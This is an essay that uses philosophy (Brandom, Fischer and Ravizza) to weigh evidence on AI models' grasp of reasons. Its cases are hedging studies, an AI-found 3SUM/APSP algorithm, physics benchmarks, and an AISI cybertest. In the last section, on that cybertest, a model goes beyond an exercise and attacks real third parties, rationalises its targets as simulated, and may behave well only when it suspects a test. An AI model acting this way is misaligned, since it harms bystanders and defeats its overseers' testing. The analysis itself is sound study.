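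The divergence score is a poor measure of overclaiming. In one of Bakhshi's own examples of an overclaim, sleep deprivation "without question" destroys the brain's capacity to retain what it has learned. An essay of such sentences would score zero, because it would contain no performed hesitancy to multiply by. Genuine markers hardly affect the score, since the difference between the experts' average and the models' changes the denominator by about 3%. So most of the gap in the scores seems to come from performed hesitancy alone.

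The instructions may have caused some of that hesitancy. Bakhshi told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", but the human writers did not have the same brief. Bakhshi thinks the instruction made the models hesitate more genuinely, and that their usual prose would look worse. It could also have had the opposite effect, since a writer told to show uncertainty may feign it. Bakhshi did not check the language model's markings against those of human readers, which leaves some doubt about all the figures.

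A larger problem is that counting phrases cannot show whether a writer's evidence justifies a claim. An unhedged assertion is not an overclaim if good evidence supports it. To find out whether models claim too much, an experimenter would have to control the evidence, for example by giving a model a trial with twenty patients, then a review of a hundred trials that reached the same conclusion, and checking whether it wrote more confidently about the review. Bakhshi's figures do give a reason not to take a model's hedges at face value, because a phrase that appears twice as often in models' essays as in people's may reflect habit more than doubt.

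### A proof that experts took up

Mathematics leaves less room for this kind of doubt, because a proof works or fails whatever its style. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives faster methods for two old problems in computer science. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers and about *n*³ for a network of *n* points. Many researchers had assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and had used that assumption to argue that other problems were hard too. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. On a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent alone would save only about 1% of the steps, and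 the method has enormous fixed overhead, so the result is of theoretical rather than practical interest.

An unreleased Anthropic model found the central algorithm. An employee had set it to work on open problems in cryptography, which included verifying and improving some constructions that are secure only if a related problem is hard. Instead, the model found a fast way to solve the related problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. It wrote 16 million tokens in the session, with no human input.

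Both of the old problems come down to multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying a tall, narrow grid by a short, wide one produces a huge square grid, but only a small share of its entries matter. Computing those entries one at a time is slow, and so is computing the whole square. In 1982, Don Coppersmith published an algorithm that computes the whole square by repeatedly splitting the job into smaller jobs, which form a branching tree. The new algorithm skips every branch that none of the wanted entries needs. This saves time only if the wanted entries share many branches, and they do because of a feature of the algebraic identity that Coppersmith's method is based on. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

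In September 2026, Anthropic showed the algorithm to researchers, who simplified and strengthened it. They replaced one of the model's steps with known results and derived a version that can look up single entries on demand. Another Anthropic model then verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

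Lean's check shows that the results are correct, but it is much weaker evidence that the model understood them, because Lean can check a proof without understanding it. Brandom gives a more general reason for caution. On his view, an inference is good in virtue of its logical form if it is good and stays good whatever we substitute for its non-logical words. "Rex is a dog and Rex is lame, so Rex is lame" passes, since we could replace "dog" and "lame" with any other predicates. But to apply this standard, we must already be able to tell good inferences from bad ones. Formal inference therefore depends on material inference, and something that could only apply formal rules would not have the concepts in the sentences it was rearranging.

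Finding a proof takes more than applying formal rules, because the rules of logic allow countless steps from any starting point and don't determine which one to take. To find this algorithm, the model had to pick out an old method that suited the problem and work out which parts of it were unnecessary. These look like material inferences about matrices and algorithms. The model also drew a consequence when it gave a reduction, which is an argument that a fast method for one problem would yield a fast method for another. The reduction distinguishes this case from blind search, which a sceptic might point out can also produce things that experts admire. Evolution produced wings that engineers study, without producing any explanation of why they work.

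The experts' response is also evidence, though weaker than it may seem. Alman and Vassilevska Williams worked through the model's argument until they could defend it themselves, and they take full responsibility for the paper. This shows that the model's text contained good reasons, since two experts now rely on them. It doesn't show that the model could have defended those reasons. The session had no human input, which means that nobody steered the model towards the answer, but also that nobody raised objections for it to respond to.

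The paper does not report how many similar sessions produced no proof or a false one, so the success rate is unknown. One success still refutes the claim that models can only repeat arguments people have already made. The evidence may apply only to mathematics, where definitions state many of a concept's connections exactly. A model that has mastered the concept *matrix* could still fail to work out what follows from calling something *exploitation*.

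### Answers that exposed experts' mistakes

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. An expert on the subject could typically solve one in a day or less without AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, gave the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3. Without the web, it got 46 right.

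The researchers had at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution matched the model's answer.

The model's answer differed from the specialists', which gave them a reason to check their work, and they changed their minds because of what they found. The model did not refute them, since it had never seen their solutions and did not argue against them. The episode is therefore a good example of people responding to reasons, while the model's contribution was closer to a second reading from a reliable instrument. Specialists who recheck their work only when a model disagrees will also miss any problem on which they and the model made the same mistake.

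Many of the specialists took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed part of the set-up so that the published answer would be wrong. One problem, for example, moves a calculation about black holes from five-dimensional spacetime to four-dimensional spacetime. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas anyway, like someone who has memorised that red berries are ripe and applies this to a blackberry. GPT-6 Astra adapted the equations and got the right answer. Its conclusion changed appropriately when the specialists changed the surrounding facts, which is what Brandom's account would lead us to look for.

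These problems required only an answer to a given question. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) has models carry out a research project from start to finish and write it up. In many of the 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, the model did not find the key literature, or struggled to explain why the project was worth doing or to support its paper's argument with earlier work. Mistakes in physics were not the main cause of failure. The model seems to be better at deriving results than at justifying the claims it builds around them. Answering for a claim takes both abilities, and a benchmark that marks only final answers tests just the first.

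### A reason recognised but not acted on

A speaker can also give the right reason and then ignore it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and disabled the safeguards that normally limit such work. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test, but the attempt did no real-world harm.

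If the model thought its targets were part of the exercise, it made a mistake of fact. AISI's first technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people. AISI therefore replayed the situation in simulation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI 2026) reports that telling the model that the target was a real person, unconnected with the test, did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

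In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a book about moral responsibility, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish *receptivity*, the ability to recognise a reason to do something, from *reactivity*, the ability to choose and act on a reason one has recognised. A smoker who explains why smoking is dangerous and then lights another cigarette is receptive to the reason but does not react to it. The replay seems to show the same pattern, in which the model recognised the reason against attacking and stated it when asked, but attacked anyway.

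The model may instead have recognised the reason only when someone asked. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that during the replays the model frequently used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. If it believed those arguments, it had dismissed the reason before it acted. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in a review of other security incidents involving its models. One recurring problem, which it calls "biased reasoning", is a failure to recognise a reason, since the model disregards or misreads evidence that it is on the real internet. Another, "recklessness", is a failure to act on a reason, since the model is willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

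The replay is evidence about which of these happened. If the model attacked *because* it thought its target was simulated, telling it that the target was real should have made it attack less often. It did not, which suggests that the belief was an excuse and not the basis of the attack, like the fingerprint for the juror who would have convicted anyway. However, the model may not have believed what it was told. The replays really were simulations, so the model was right that the target was not real, even if its arguments were bad. If it disbelieved the false statement, its continued attacks would not necessarily show that it ignored a reason.

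A better test would ask the model, in the same run and just before it acted, whether the target was a real person and whether an attack would hurt them. If it answered yes to both and immediately attacked, it would be hard to argue that it had not recognised the reason against attacking. If the questions stopped it from attacking, the problem would be that it did not notice the reason unprompted, and a reminder might partly help.

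Fischer and Ravizza call an agent weakly responsive to reasons if there is at least one possible situation in which it would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that current language models show some of this responsiveness, for instance when they have to balance honesty with helpfulness. The AISI case does not refute this claim, because some other reason might have stopped the attacks. But the standard is so low that a thief who would return a wallet only for a million pounds meets it. Fischer and Ravizza later required more, including that the agent recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand. A model that calls an attack harmful when questioned, but finds bad arguments for thinking it harmless when it has a task to finish, does not obviously meet that requirement.

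None of this shows that Mythos 5 lacks the concept of harm, just as lighting a cigarette doesn't show that a smoker lacks it. Brandom's account makes this a little less clear, because someone who accepts that it is wrong to hurt bystanders is committed to acting accordingly. People often break such commitments, and others then hold them to account. But if a speaker never kept this one, we would begin to doubt that it had accepted anything about bystanders at all. Mythos 5 stayed within the exercise in 34 of its 43 original runs, but we can't tell from that count whether it held back for the sake of other people or found an easier way to finish.

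AISI ran the scenario many times, but it was one kind of task under unusually permissive conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said they were being tested. They may have become better at acting on the reason not to hurt people, or they may have behaved well because they thought they were being tested. To tell these apart, researchers would need a test the models did not recognise as one.
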